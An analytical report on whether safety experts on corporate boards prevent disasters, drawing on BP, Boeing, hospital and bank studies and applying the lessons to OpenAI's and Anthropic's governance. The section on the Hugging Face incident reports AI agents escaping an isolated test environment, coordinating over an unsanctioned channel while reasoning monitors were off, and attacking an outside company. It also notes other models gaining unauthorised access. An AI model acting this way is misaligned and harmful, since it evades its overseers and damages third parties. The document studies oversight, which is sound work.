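BP and Boeing both had fatal or dangerous accidents after they added experts to their boards, but two companies are too few to show whether the experts made accidents less likely. Researchers would have to compare many companies, and nobody seems to have done this for directors' safety expertise and catastrophes. Studies of related questions have mixed results. Hospitals whose boards know more about the quality of care tend to treat patients better, but banks with more financial experts on their boards took more risk before the 2008 crisis and did worse during it.

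Two reviews found very little research on boards and safety in general. *Boards of directors' influences on occupational health and safety* (2021), by Ebbevi, Von Thiele Schwarz and colleagues, collected 49 publications, 28 of them mostly empirical. None measured how much boards affect safety or tested how they do so. Britain's Health and Safety Executive searched again in 2022 for the nuclear regulator. Its report, *Exploring the Relationships Between Corporate Governance and Safety* (2023), found seven relevant papers, none of which directly tested whether good governance improves safety.

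HSE then examined ten disasters, including Texas City, Deepwater Horizon and the 737 MAX crashes. It concluded that many boards lacked the competence to act even as an "intelligent customer" on safety. Like shareholders' lawsuits, these cases involve only organisations that had already suffered disasters. HSE acknowledged that other organisations may have the same faults without being investigated.

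### Why good experts can look harmful

Companies often appoint a safety expert because they have just had an accident, as BP did after Deepwater Horizon. This creates a selection problem, because the companies with experts were more dangerous to begin with.

Suppose 1,000 companies run hazardous plants. Half are badly run and have a 10 percent chance of a serious accident each year, and the other half are well run and have a 1 percent chance. In the first year, about 50 of the badly run companies and 5 of the well-run ones have an accident. Those 55 companies each appoint a safety expert to the board, and no other company does. Suppose also that the experts are good at their job and cut each company's risk by a fifth. In the second year, a researcher would expect to find this:

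| | Badly run companies | Well-run companies | Accidents | Accident rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert on the board | 50 | 5 | 4 | 7.3% |
| No expert | 450 | 495 | 50 | 5.3% |

The 55 companies with experts had accidents more often than the companies without them, even though each expert made their company safer. Without the experts, the accident rate at these companies would have been 9.2 percent.

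Comparing these companies before and after the appointments would instead make the experts look too effective. All 55 had an accident in the first year, and only about 5 would have one in the second even if the experts did nothing, so the experts would seem to have prevented 50 accidents. Experts can also look better than they are if well-run companies are more likely to appoint them without waiting for an accident.

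Researchers can reduce these errors by following the same companies for many years and comparing them with similar ones. They can do this best when an outside rule forces some companies to change their boards, because the timing of the change then doesn't depend on those companies' own accidents.

Even with such a rule, catastrophes are too rare for most studies. Suppose an expert could halve a company's annual chance of a catastrophe, from 1 in 100 to 1 in 200. A researcher would need to observe about 100 companies with experts and 100 without for 47 years to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference with a standard statistical test. Most researchers study more frequent events instead, such as workplace injuries.

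### Accidents and injuries

In *Flying safe* (2025), Khadivar, Fardnia and Walker came closest to studying catastrophes. They collected data on accidents at 372 airlines in 70 countries between 1990 and 2016, but had board data for only 107 of the airlines. They counted any accident that killed or seriously injured someone or badly damaged an aircraft, except those with causes such as hijackings and collisions with wildlife. Airlines whose directors had more qualifications had fewer accidents the following year. Taken literally, the result means that one more qualification per director goes with 86 percent fewer accidents.

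That is implausibly large, and there are other reasons for doubt. Every academic or professional qualification counted, so a law degree mattered as much as one in aeronautical engineering. Directors had an average of 1.94 qualifications in years with an accident and 1.95 in years without, so the effect appears only after statistical adjustments. The paper reports controls for each airline's permanent characteristics, but also a separate effect for English-style legal systems. Those controls should have absorbed that effect, because an airline's legal system hardly ever changes. The study is weak evidence that well-qualified boards help, and it hardly bears on safety expertise.

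The airline data may also show the selection problem. Independent directors held 85 percent of board seats in years with accidents and 82 percent in years without. The authors suggested that cause and effect might be hard to separate here, or that the difference might arise because the airlines that had accidents had larger boards.

The best-designed research on injuries concerns directors' independence. In 2003 the New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq began to require that most of a listed company's directors be independent. *How Board Independence Can Affect Employee Safety and Health* (2024), on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, describes how researchers compared changes in injury rates at companies that had to change their boards with those at companies that already complied. They used almost 35,000 annual observations of individual workplaces. Injury and illness rates fell 9 to 10 percent at the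 companies that had to change, relative to the others, according to Safety+Health's *Independence on corporate boards benefits worker safety, researchers say*.

This is much stronger causal evidence than the airline study, because the exchanges decided when the boards changed. However, the companies that had to change started with about 4.4 more cases per 100 workers, so they had more room to improve. As Texas City showed, a falling injury rate is also a poor guide to the risk of an explosion.

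If the finding is right, directors can make workplaces safer without being safety experts. Similarly, Zhang (2025), in *Essays on Corporate Social Responsibility*, found fewer injuries at companies whose chief executives had gained general management skills by working in several industries. But chief executives have far more control over daily work than directors do, so this is weak evidence about whom to put on a board.

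Directors with experience of environmental issues are a closer parallel to safety experts, because they know about a particular kind of harm, not just about the industry. Asad (2023) cites a 2019 study by Homroy and Slechten, which found lower greenhouse gas emissions at companies whose independent directors had this experience. But a company that already plans to cut emissions may recruit such directors. Its board can also check every year whether emissions are falling, while it has no equivalent figure for the risk of a catastrophe.

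### Hospital boards

Hospitals are easier to study than refineries because enough patients die for researchers to compare death rates, and researchers can adjust for how ill the patients were. Jha and Epstein (2010) surveyed more than 700 chairs of US hospital boards for *Hospital governance and the quality of care*. HealthLeaders reported that 87 percent of chairs at high-performing hospitals said their boards had moderate or substantial expertise in the quality of care, compared with 66 percent at low-performing ones.

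The chairs rated their own boards, and few of them reported any dedicated training in the subject. A chair who knows the hospital is doing well may also rate the board more generously. Jha and Epstein wrote that they could not confirm a causal link.

Jha and colleagues later surveyed 132 chairs in England. The English chairs had more expertise than the Americans and spent more time on quality, but the link between the board's engagement and the hospital's performance was generally weaker in England. Chairs in both countries tended to greatly overestimate how good their hospitals were, which is another reason to distrust their self-ratings.

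Studies of doctors and nurses in charge of hospitals avoid this problem, because medical careers are documented. *Clinical leadership and hospital performance* (2016) reviews research on clinicians in leadership roles. In all but one of the studies of quality, hospitals with more clinicians in these roles gave better care. A later review, *Do health-care institutions perform better under leaders with medical or non-medical backgrounds?* (2024), includes British research in which patients reported better experiences at hospitals with more clinicians on their boards. It also includes a study that found no difference in death rates or patients' experiences.

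This is probably the best evidence in favour of expert directors. A doctor on a hospital board knows how treatment can kill a patient, much as a flight-control engineer on Boeing's board would know how software can crash an aircraft. But the clinicians on British hospital boards include medical directors and chief nurses, who are managers as well as directors. Their hospitals may do better because of how they manage the wards rather than the questions they ask in the boardroom.

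What boards do also seems to matter. In 2009, Jiang and colleagues compared death rates at 490 US hospitals, after adjusting for patients' risk. *The role of hospital managers in quality and patient safety* (2014) gives their results as scores, where lower is better.

| Board practice | Mortality score with it | Mortality score without it |
|---|---|---|
| A committee for quality | 6.2 | 7.9 |
| Quality as a specific item at board meetings | 6.5 | 8.6 |
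| Executives' performance reviews linked to quality and safety | 6.6 | 7.6 |
| Reports to the board on corrective action after adverse events | 7.0 | 6.6 |

The first three differences were statistically significant and the last was not. A well-run hospital may have both a quality committee and fewer deaths without one causing the other. Still, Boeing's board lacked the first two practices for aircraft safety before 2019, and a board can adopt them without replacing any directors.

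### Auditing and banking

Directors on an audit committee, like directors overseeing safety, have to judge figures prepared by managers who want those figures to look good. Wang, Xie and Zhu (2015), in *Industry Expertise of Independent Directors and Board Monitoring*, studied earnings management, in which managers use accounting choices to make profits look the way they want. They found significantly less of it at companies whose audit committees included independent directors with experience in the company's industry. Directors who know the industry are presumably quicker to notice a figure that looks wrong.

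This result is encouraging, but the study is about industry experience rather than accounting training, and executives can manage earnings without committing fraud. The study therefore does not show that financial experts prevent serious accounting failures, or that an audit committee would notice one in time.

The evidence from banks is less encouraging. In *Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance*, Minton, Taillard and Williamson (2014) found that US banks with more financial experts among their independent directors took more risk before the 2007–2008 financial crisis. Those banks performed slightly better before the crisis and much worse during it. In a 2010 version of the paper, they found that banks with more experts had lower share returns during the crisis, and that the effect was stronger at larger banks.

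Minton and colleagues thought their results were consistent with expert directors having supported the extra risk. Selection could also explain part of the pattern, since a bank that plans to trade complicated securities has good reason to recruit directors who understand them. Or the experts may have understood the risks and accepted them for the benefit of shareholders, who keep the profits when a risky strategy works and can leave creditors and taxpayers with much of the loss when it fails. An oil company's shareholders do not bear all the losses from an explosion either, so an expert director there might also accept risks for their benefit.

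That explanation fits less well in Germany, where cooperative banks belong to their members and have no stock-market investors to please. *Impact of Supervisory Board Members' Professional Background on Banks' Risk-Taking* (Froneberg, Kiesel and Schiereck, 2015) studied 200 of these banks from 2004 to 2009. Banks with more financial expertise on their supervisory boards took more risk and performed no better. The researchers suspected that overconfidence was the reason.

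Experts may also share too many assumptions. In *When experts become liabilities* (2016), Almandoz and Tilcsik used data on more than 1,300 US community banks over 17 years to argue that a bank with a high proportion of bankers on its board is more likely to fail when its decisions are very uncertain, for example because it is growing fast. IESE (2016), the business school where Almandoz taught, reported a clear link between expert-dominated boards and failure. The Trusted Professional, an accountants' publication, quoted the two researchers as saying that unfamiliar situations call for flexible thinking and "a healthy dose of disagreement".

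These results are a warning about industry expertise in particular. A career in banking teaches people how to make money from risk as well as how to control it. The closest equivalent in banking to a process-safety specialist is a former bank examiner or head of risk, who might behave quite differently from a former chief executive. BP's refining executives, who were reassured by injury rates, had the kind of expertise these studies measured. Several current Boeing directors who ran aerospace companies have it too, though some also have engineering backgrounds.

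### Better questions, or deference to one expert

The usual argument for appointing expert directors is that they will ask better questions and recognise warnings earlier. *Roles and behaviours of diligent and dynamic healthcare boards* provides some direct evidence about questions. It describes strong leadership by nurses at four of the six hospital organisations studied, including one chief nurse who saw her role as "pricking the conscience of the board continuously". It also reports that other directors listened carefully when a finance director commented on a patient's story, so people outside the specialism could influence the discussion too. These observations do not show that patients were safer as a result.

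The evidence that experts recognise warnings earlier is more indirect and comes mainly from audit committees. A researcher could test the idea fairly cheaply by giving old board papers, such as BP's reports from before Texas City, to directors with and without experience of process safety. The researcher could then count how many in each group asked for the two missing indicators.

When a board has only one expert on a subject, the other directors may stop thinking about it. *Hospital board oversight of quality and safety* warns against leaving safety entirely to the medical or nursing director, because this takes responsibility away from the board as a whole. The warning is based on interviews, not a comparison of death rates, but it fits what happened at Boeing in 2019, when the other directors left much of the fact-finding on the MAX to Edmund Giambastiani.

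The expert may also be too isolated to change the board's mind. Research on women directors offers a rough parallel. Post, Ketchen and colleagues (2020) studied medical product recalls between 2002 and 2013. Companies with at least two women on the board recalled life-threatening products almost a month sooner than companies with all-male boards, but companies with only one woman were no faster. In a 2025 study of 266 companies, described in TUN's *Female Leadership on Corporate Boards Boosts Workplace Safety*, companies with more women on the board had fewer injuries, especially if the women held powerful committee posts. The researchers thought these posts made it easier for the women to speak up and be heard.

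Experts are not a minority in the same sense, and a lone engineer may have more authority on a technical question than a lone woman had on a recall. Still, a second expert could support the first or point out a mistake that nobody else on the board would catch. The bank research is a reason not to fill the board with people from the same industry. Two or three specialists, preferably from different fields, would leave room for directors willing to question their certainty.

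## What the cases imply for the boards of AI companies

OpenAI's safety committee includes two researchers who have studied how AI models fail. A trust chooses most of Anthropic's directors, but the trust's recent recruits come mainly from law and economics. Neither company has had a disaster comparable to Texas City or the 737 MAX crashes, so any lesson from BP and Boeing is an inference.

At an AI developer, safety expertise means knowing how a model could cause a catastrophe and how developers test for that danger and control it. A model might help someone make a biological weapon, for example, or break into computer systems against its developer's wishes. A director can know the software business well without knowing any of this.

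### Who oversees safety in late 2026

OpenAI has two boards. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, controls OpenAI Group PBC, the company that builds and sells the models. Because the company is a public benefit corporation (PBC), its directors must weigh a stated public purpose as well as shareholders' profits. The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation's board but also oversees safety at the company.

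Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, originally sat on the committee. Fortune (2024) reported that he left in September 2024, when the committee also gained the power to delay a launch until the company had dealt with safety concerns. Zico Kolter, who heads the machine-learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. In 2023 Kolter and his colleagues had shown that a program could write strings of text that made chatbots answer dangerous requests. The other members in 2025 included Paul Nakasone, a former head of US Cyber Command, according to Fortune (2025).

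In October 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed OpenAI to restructure in return for 20 commitments. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that criticised the restructuring, has checked each commitment. On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only its mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, not shareholders' financial interests. The safety and security committee can require precautions, including halting a release. Its chair observes the company's board meetings but sits only on the OpenAI Foundation's board, and OpenAI had a year to find a second director who sat only on that board.

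The committee has used its power at least twice. Kolter testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman in May 2026 that the committee had formally requested two delays and had caused others by asking for more information. He said nobody had pushed back. OpenAI has not published the reasons for the delays or the contract that defines the committee's rights.

Not For Private Gain complained in September 2026 that OpenAI had not yet named the second director. The OpenAI Foundation has since appointed Paul Christiano, who led OpenAI's research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) from 2017 to 2021 and later evaluated models for the US government. He also joined the safety committee. He will be a non-voting observer on the company's board, so he appears to meet the requirement.

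Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October before a planned stock-market listing, describes a Long-Term Benefit Trust that can elect and remove a majority of the company's directors. The trustees have no financial stake in the company. Anthropic's seven founders will control 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors.

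*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Morley, Berger and Simmerman, 2023), written by the lawyers who advised Anthropic on the Trust, described it as a group of experts in AI and ethics. In its filing, Anthropic lists the intended expertise as AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Recent recruits fit the later items on this list better than AI safety. Anthropic has added Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US central bank, and chose Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar for his background in law, governance and international affairs. Cuéllar had also helped lead a study of advanced AI for California's governor. Christiano was one of the first trustees but left in 2024 to work for the government.

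The Trust's choices for the board have been similar. It appointed Vas Narasimhan, a physician and the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, whom Anthropic praised for overseeing the development and approval of more than 35 medicines in a heavily regulated industry. His experience is useful, and similar to what Arthur Collins brought to Boeing from Medtronic, but it does not include knowledge of how an AI model can go wrong. Dario Amodei probably has the best-documented background in AI safety of any director, having published research on it before he co-founded Anthropic. As chief executive, however, he is also the manager the other directors are supposed to oversee, as Dennis Muilenburg was at Boeing.

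In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) concluded that the founders could overrule the Trust if the employees sided with them. He thought the Trust looked like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

Microsoft, a much older listed company, has a more conventional arrangement. In 2024 it reported that its board's Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee oversaw its responsible AI policies. None of the 12 directors it nominated that year had made a career in AI safety, though Reid Hoffman had been on OpenAI's board.

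| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Microsoft (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body | Safety and Security Committee of the Foundation's board | Board of directors, with a majority chosen by the Trust | A board committee that also covers environmental and social policy |
| Main power | Can halt a release | The Trust can replace most directors | Oversight and guidance |
| People with a background in AI safety | Kolter and Christiano | Amodei, the chief executive | None evident |

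OpenAI's arrangement is the closest of the three to what the CSB asked of BP in 2007, because it puts independent specialists on the committee that oversees the hazard. That committee also has clearer power to stop something than BP's or Boeing's ever had.

### Does the Delaware duty of oversight apply?

OpenAI Group and Anthropic are Delaware corporations, so their directors owe the same duty of oversight as Boeing's. (Microsoft is incorporated in Washington State, where Delaware rulings are influential but not binding.) No Delaware court appears to have decided a Caremark claim about the dangers of an AI model, so the argument here rests on older cases.

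The easier part of the argument is that AI safety is mission critical. Blue Bell's directors had to monitor food safety because the company made only ice cream, and OpenAI and Anthropic similarly sell little besides access to AI models. Anthropic's stated public purpose includes the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI". A director of either company would struggle to convince a judge that safety was a side issue. The point is more debatable for Microsoft, which also sells office software and video games.

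The doctrine's connection to legal compliance is the harder part, because a model can do great damage without its developer breaking any law. The SolarWinds suit failed partly because the hackers, not the company, had committed the crime.

Legal scholars disagreed about the scope of the duty long before anyone applied it to AI. Elizabeth Pollman's *Corporate Oversight and Disobedience* (2019) treats it mainly as a way to keep companies within the law. Stephen Bainbridge's *Caremark and Enterprise Risk Management* (2009) warns that judges who punish failures of risk management will end up second-guessing how much risk a business should take. Leo Strine, who wrote the Blue Bell opinion as Delaware's chief justice, and two co-authors took a broader view of the board's task in *Caremark and ESG, Perfect Together* (2021). The paper argues that boards should oversee legal compliance and the company's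 effects on society together, because a company that aims well above the legal minimum is less likely to fall below it.

Pollman's and Bainbridge's position is closer to current Delaware law. Zurn, ruling for Boeing's directors in 2026, treated even unrealistic production targets as a business decision. A judge would probably treat an AI company's decision to release a model a month early in much the same way, unless a statute said otherwise.

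California has passed such a statute, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report serious safety incidents to the state. A company that ignores its own framework now breaks the law. That makes a Caremark claim much more plausible, because shareholders could allege that directors knowingly allowed the violation.

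But the company writes the framework. Not For Private Gain found that OpenAI's older safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, commits the company to stop developing a model that reaches critical capabilities in certain areas. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate, narrower document to comply with SB 53, which omits that commitment and applies largely to models that outsiders can use. A shareholder would have a weaker case if a board let the company break only the older policy, even though that policy contains the more important promises.

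Public benefit status protects directors who spend money on safety but does little to punish those who don't. Anthropic explains that Delaware law permits its directors to balance shareholders' interests against its public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. Only shareholders with large enough stakes can sue over that balancing, so a member of the public harmed by a model could not. OpenAI's charter is stricter because it bars directors from considering shareholders' profits in safety decisions, but the attorneys general are the most likely to enforce that rule.

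OpenAI's structure raises another legal question because its safety committee belongs to the Foundation, while a shareholder's suit would be against the directors of OpenAI Group. Those directors would presumably cite the committee as their oversight system, and the overlap between the two boards would help them. A court might still ask what OpenAI Group's own board did to oversee safety.

The claim most likely to succeed, then, would resemble the one about Lion Air. Both companies could probably show that they had some system for overseeing safety. They would be in more trouble if their directors had learned of a specific, serious incident and done nothing, and something similar had then happened on a larger scale. OpenAI had an incident of roughly that kind in July 2026.

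### The Hugging Face incident

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software. According to Not For Private Gain's account, compiled from OpenAI's reports and the press, about 1,200 AI agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files through a channel that was not supposed to exist. Around 700 of them joined the attack, running code on Hugging Face's servers, stealing credentials and copying private code.

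Staff had several chances to recognise the problem. The agents began using an improvised message board on 12 May, and some employees noticed it that month but did not grasp its significance. On 27 June OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI patched it and resumed the tests three days later. After the attack began, the company took a week to realise that its own models were responsible.

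Nobody died, and the incident was far smaller than any of the disasters at BP or Boeing. It resembled what BP calls a high-potential incident. Anthropic and Meta have also found that their models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. This makes the incident the best available evidence of how lessons from refineries and aircraft might apply to AI companies.

### Lessons that seem to carry over

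BP's directors received injury rates, which were almost no help in judging the risk of explosions. The nearest equivalent at an AI company is probably a figure for how often its chatbot refuses harmful requests. This figure is easy to collect and matters to users, but directors would not have learned from it that agents in a test environment were sharing ways to get out. A board should therefore name the catastrophes it worries about and then ask which figure would get worse before each one.

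OpenAI's committee may have a related gap in its oversight. Its best-known power is to delay releases, but these models caused damage before they were released. The attorneys general also gave the committee the right to approve the company's actions on safety and security. That right might cover training and testing, but OpenAI has not explained how it interprets it.

Another problem at BP was that company-wide totals hid how few high-potential incidents its US refineries recorded. Such totals can also hide a dangerous gap at an AI company. In *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Constantin (2026) reported that Anthropic had left its biological weapons filters off for about 11 months in one channel, which contractors used. Anthropic disclosed this itself in its August 2026 Risk Report.

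The number of exchanges of all kinds that the company handled in those months is not public, but if it was 100 billion, the gap affected 0.13 percent of them. A board that asked what share of exchanges had the filters on would have been told "99.9 percent". A better question would have been whether the filters were off in any channel. OpenAI's figures could have misled a director in a similar way, since OpenAI acknowledged that the monitors it uses to read models' reasoning did not run on the tests that led to the attack.

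Warnings also need a route from engineers to directors. At Boeing, a factory manager's fears about the MAX reached senior executives but not the board. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether its safety committee heard about the message board or the server crash before the attack on Hugging Face. SB 53 helps by requiring large developers to have an anonymous channel for employees' concerns about catastrophic risk, and to share the reports with directors at least once a quarter. That is better than anything Boeing had in 2018. But the whole sequence, from the agents' first use of the message board to OpenAI's public disclosure, took only ten weeks, so it could have fallen between two quarterly reports. Serious incidents need a faster reporting rule, like the one at Boeing's safety committee, so that directors hear of them while they can still act.

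Anthropic shares the unredacted version of its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* with its board, the Trust and all full-time employees. BP's directors would have found such a document useful. An engineer who thinks the roadmap is wrong knows what the directors have read, which should make it easier to correct them. But the roadmap still gives directors the managers' account, so an employee who disagrees needs some way to reply.

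Duane Wilson's expertise did little at BP, where he could not make anyone act. He told the board what remained to be done at BP's refineries, and OSHA still found hundreds of violations. Kolter and Christiano have more authority than Wilson had, but they may lack time and help. Everyone on OpenAI's committee serves part time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the company. If it employs no one, Kolter and Christiano, though excellent researchers, depend on OpenAI's own staff to tell them what to look at.

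Anthropic's Trust has roughly the opposite problem. It can demand an outside review of the company's risk reports, but it had not done so by August 2026, according to Constantin. It may have had a good reason, since Anthropic was arranging outside reviews on its own. Still, people without technical training may be slow to order a review if they cannot tell whether a report needs one.

### A director reads a risk report

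Anthropic publishes a Risk Report about twice a year. Part of the August 2026 edition covers automated research, the use of AI to build better AI. If AI makes research much faster, the company's models may improve faster than anyone can test them. Anthropic's safety policy therefore has an early-warning threshold, which *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes as the point where AI-assisted research doubles the pace of improvement.

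In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic was less definite in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, read both versions. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but METR thought Anthropic had plausibly crossed the threshold already. METR calculated from the company's private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than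 two".

A director who had the August report could have asked two kinds of questions. The table gives examples, with answers from METR's work and Anthropic's private report.

| Question | What a director needs to ask it | Likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| What is your best estimate, and could the true figure be above two? | Independence | Just under two, and yes |
| Why doesn't the public version include that? | Independence | Unknown |
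| What will we do differently once we cross the threshold? | Independence | Unknown, but Anthropic needed an answer within three months |
| How much does the estimate depend on which tests and models you include? | Technical knowledge | A great deal |
| Staff feel 12 times faster, so why has progress only doubled? | Technical knowledge | AI speeds up only part of the work |
| How much of the acceleration is due to AI? | Technical knowledge | Perhaps 80 percent, by METR's guess |

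Any careful reader could have asked the first three questions. "Not yet by a factor of 2" is an odd way to describe a number, and someone who has reviewed a company's accounts would want to know how close it was. If Anthropic gave its directors the private version, as seems likely, they could have objected to the public wording without knowing anything about AI.

The other questions are harder. METR's main estimate in November was that Anthropic's scores on an index combining many tests of what models can do had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). A director needs to know some statistics to see that the choice of method matters more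 here than the confidence interval suggests, and enough about AI to judge which method is best.

The figure of 12 came from informal polls in which Anthropic's employees estimated how much faster its best internal model made them at their own work. It is compatible with an overall speedup below the threshold of two, however alarming it sounds. Suppose half the time in a research project goes into writing code and analysing results, and AI makes that half 12 times faster. The other half is spent waiting for training runs, which AI does not shorten. The project now takes 0.5 + 0.5/12, or 54 percent, of its former time, so it runs about 1.8 times as fast. An expert would also ask whether anything might soon shorten the waiting. METR studied such bottlenecks, but Anthropic removed that analysis from the published version.

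The last question affects whether the company had crossed the threshold at all. If the overall pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.8 times its earlier level. A director would need to check the exact wording of the policy to see whether the threshold counts all of the acceleration or only AI's share.

METR's earlier work shows how technical knowledge can expose a problem that an independent reviewer without it would probably miss. When METR (2026) reviewed the same part of Anthropic's February report, it found that the evidence did not adequately support the company's conclusion. Part of that evidence was a staff survey, and METR's own research had found that people answer such surveys inaccurately. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (METR, 2026) also objected that the argument overlooked the possibility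 that AI might greatly accelerate research before it could automate all of it. A director without technical training might have thought of this objection, but probably would not have known about the problem with surveys.

On 10 November Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not because of its observations of current ones. The day before, it had concluded that its newest released model did not meet the threshold by itself. Zinner points out that both statements can be true. The questions Anthropic's directors or trustees asked about the August report are not public, so they may have raised every question in the table.

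If models improve twice as fast as before, directors should also get these reports more often, because six months will bring as much progress as a year did. Annual reports were already too infrequent for BP's directors, and refinery technology changes far more slowly than AI.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Process safety specialists have had decades to settle their standards. When the CSB said that BP should count losses of containment and overdue inspections, nobody in the field seriously disputed those measures. AI developers mostly write their own thresholds and can change them. According to its table of contents, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers recent changes to two thresholds, one for automated research and one for new biological and chemical weapons. Such changes may be justified in a young field, but directors have no outside standard to compare them with.

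AI companies also have less reliable instruments. Constantin reported that some of Anthropic's clearest tests had become saturated, meaning models score so highly on them that the results no longer distinguish a capable model from a more dangerous one. The gauge on the Texas City tower had the same defect, since it could not measure liquid above nine feet. Engineers knew how to build a better gauge, but researchers are still working out how to test for some of the abilities that worry them.

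AI experts also disagree more than process-safety engineers do. Two process-safety engineers would almost certainly have agreed that people should not be sitting in trailers beside a blowdown drum during a startup. But METR's own team was not unanimous that AI progress had doubled. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thought Anthropic had already crossed its threshold, while the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year. A board that recruits an AI expert is therefore partly choosing which view it will hear.

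Many of the experts have ties to the companies. Christiano used to work for OpenAI, and METR grew out of a research centre he founded. Kolter co-founded Gray Swan, a firm that tests AI companies' models. METR has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, which have given it free access to their models. These ties are not evidence of bias, and Boeing's expert directors also came from its suppliers and customers. But oil companies could choose from thousands of retired refining engineers, and AI safety is a much smaller and younger field. A company that excluded everyone with ties to a major developer would have very few candidates left.

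These boards are also largely untested. Investigators could examine what BP's directors had read before Texas City because 15 people died there, and Boeing's emails became public after two fatal crashes. At OpenAI and Anthropic, outsiders know what the charters permit and have learned a little from court testimony about what happened. A director who seems well qualified may be passive in a crisis, and Anthropic's Trust may equally perform better than its members' CVs suggest.

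The cases are still relevant to AI companies. The lessons about information and authority depend mostly on how large organisations work, and AI companies also have managers, deadlines and competitors. The lesson about expertise is less certain to apply. It was fairly clear what the safety expert missing from BP's board should have known, but AI experts still disagree about what the relevant knowledge is.

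### Expert directors, outside evaluators or regulators

The main argument for expert directors is that they take part in board decisions about budgets, pay and new chief executives, which outside evaluators rarely do. OpenAI's committee provides some encouraging evidence, because its chair understands the models and it has delayed some of them. But without knowing the reasons for the delays, nobody can tell whether they made anything safer.

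The bank studies give boards a reason to choose experts carefully, since financial experts seem to have helped banks take more risk. Similarly, a former executive of an AI company may know how to build models quickly but have little experience of stopping one. Someone who has spent years trying to make models misbehave is better suited to the job. OpenAI now has two such people, who can check each other's reasoning. Anthropic's Trust could use its next appointments to add one or two who are independent of management.

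An evaluator can give a company far more time than a part-time director can. METR placed the equivalent of two and a half full-time people at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews, and took no payment. Its account of the threshold was clearer than the one the company had given the public, and Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for Anthropic's safety policy, said many of its conclusions matched his own.

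Anthropic controlled the evidence for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It removed most of what METR had found most informative from the report, on the grounds that it could help competitors. It could also turn down individual requests, and METR did not try the unreleased models itself. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of an earlier and smaller review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). It made no redactions in that case, but an evaluator who hopes to be invited back may be tempted to write cautiously.

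Better technology could solve some of this. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a test in which an outside institute, AVERI, evaluated a Google model without seeing its inner workings, while Google did not see the questions in advance. The two sides encrypted what they wanted to keep private and ran the test on secure hardware. The method has so far worked for a small model and a standard set of harmful requests. It would be harder to use in a study like METR's, which relied on interviews and internal records.

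A simpler remedy is for the evaluator to report to the board as well as the public. Directors already have to keep the company's secrets, so managers would have much less reason to redact the evidence. BP tried something similar with Wilson, but he covered only five refineries. The Trust could use its power to demand an outside review on a subject it chose itself, and it could hire the evaluator itself instead of leaving that to managers. Someone who receives the findings would still have to understand them, so evaluators reduce a board's need for expertise but don't remove it.

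The basic argument for regulation is that only a government can make every competitor slow down at once, since each board is responsible for a single company. Anthropic said in its filing that it would host outside evaluators unilaterally, but by Mowshowitz's reading, it would slow its AI development only if the whole industry did. A safety expert on its board might well agree that slowing down alone would let a less careful company take the lead. Boeing's directors approved the MAX under similar pressure from Airbus.

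Regulators can also require information that managers would prefer to keep private. The attorney general's agreement with OpenAI includes an unusual and sensible provision that allows the state to hire experts at the Foundation's expense. But regulators need expertise as much as boards do, and they compete for the same people. Christiano still advises the US government's AI testing centre, but he will take no part in the centre's evaluations of models now that he is on OpenAI's board.

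Existing penalties are small as well. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, which Anthropic took in about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026, when its revenue was $16.8 billion. OSHA's 2010 penalty against BP was about 50 times the SB 53 maximum, but the FAA probably got quicker results at Boeing by stopping the expansion of MAX production. An equivalent power over AI companies would let a regulator stop a company from training or using a model until it had fixed a specific problem. To use that power well, the regulator would need people who could recognise the problem.
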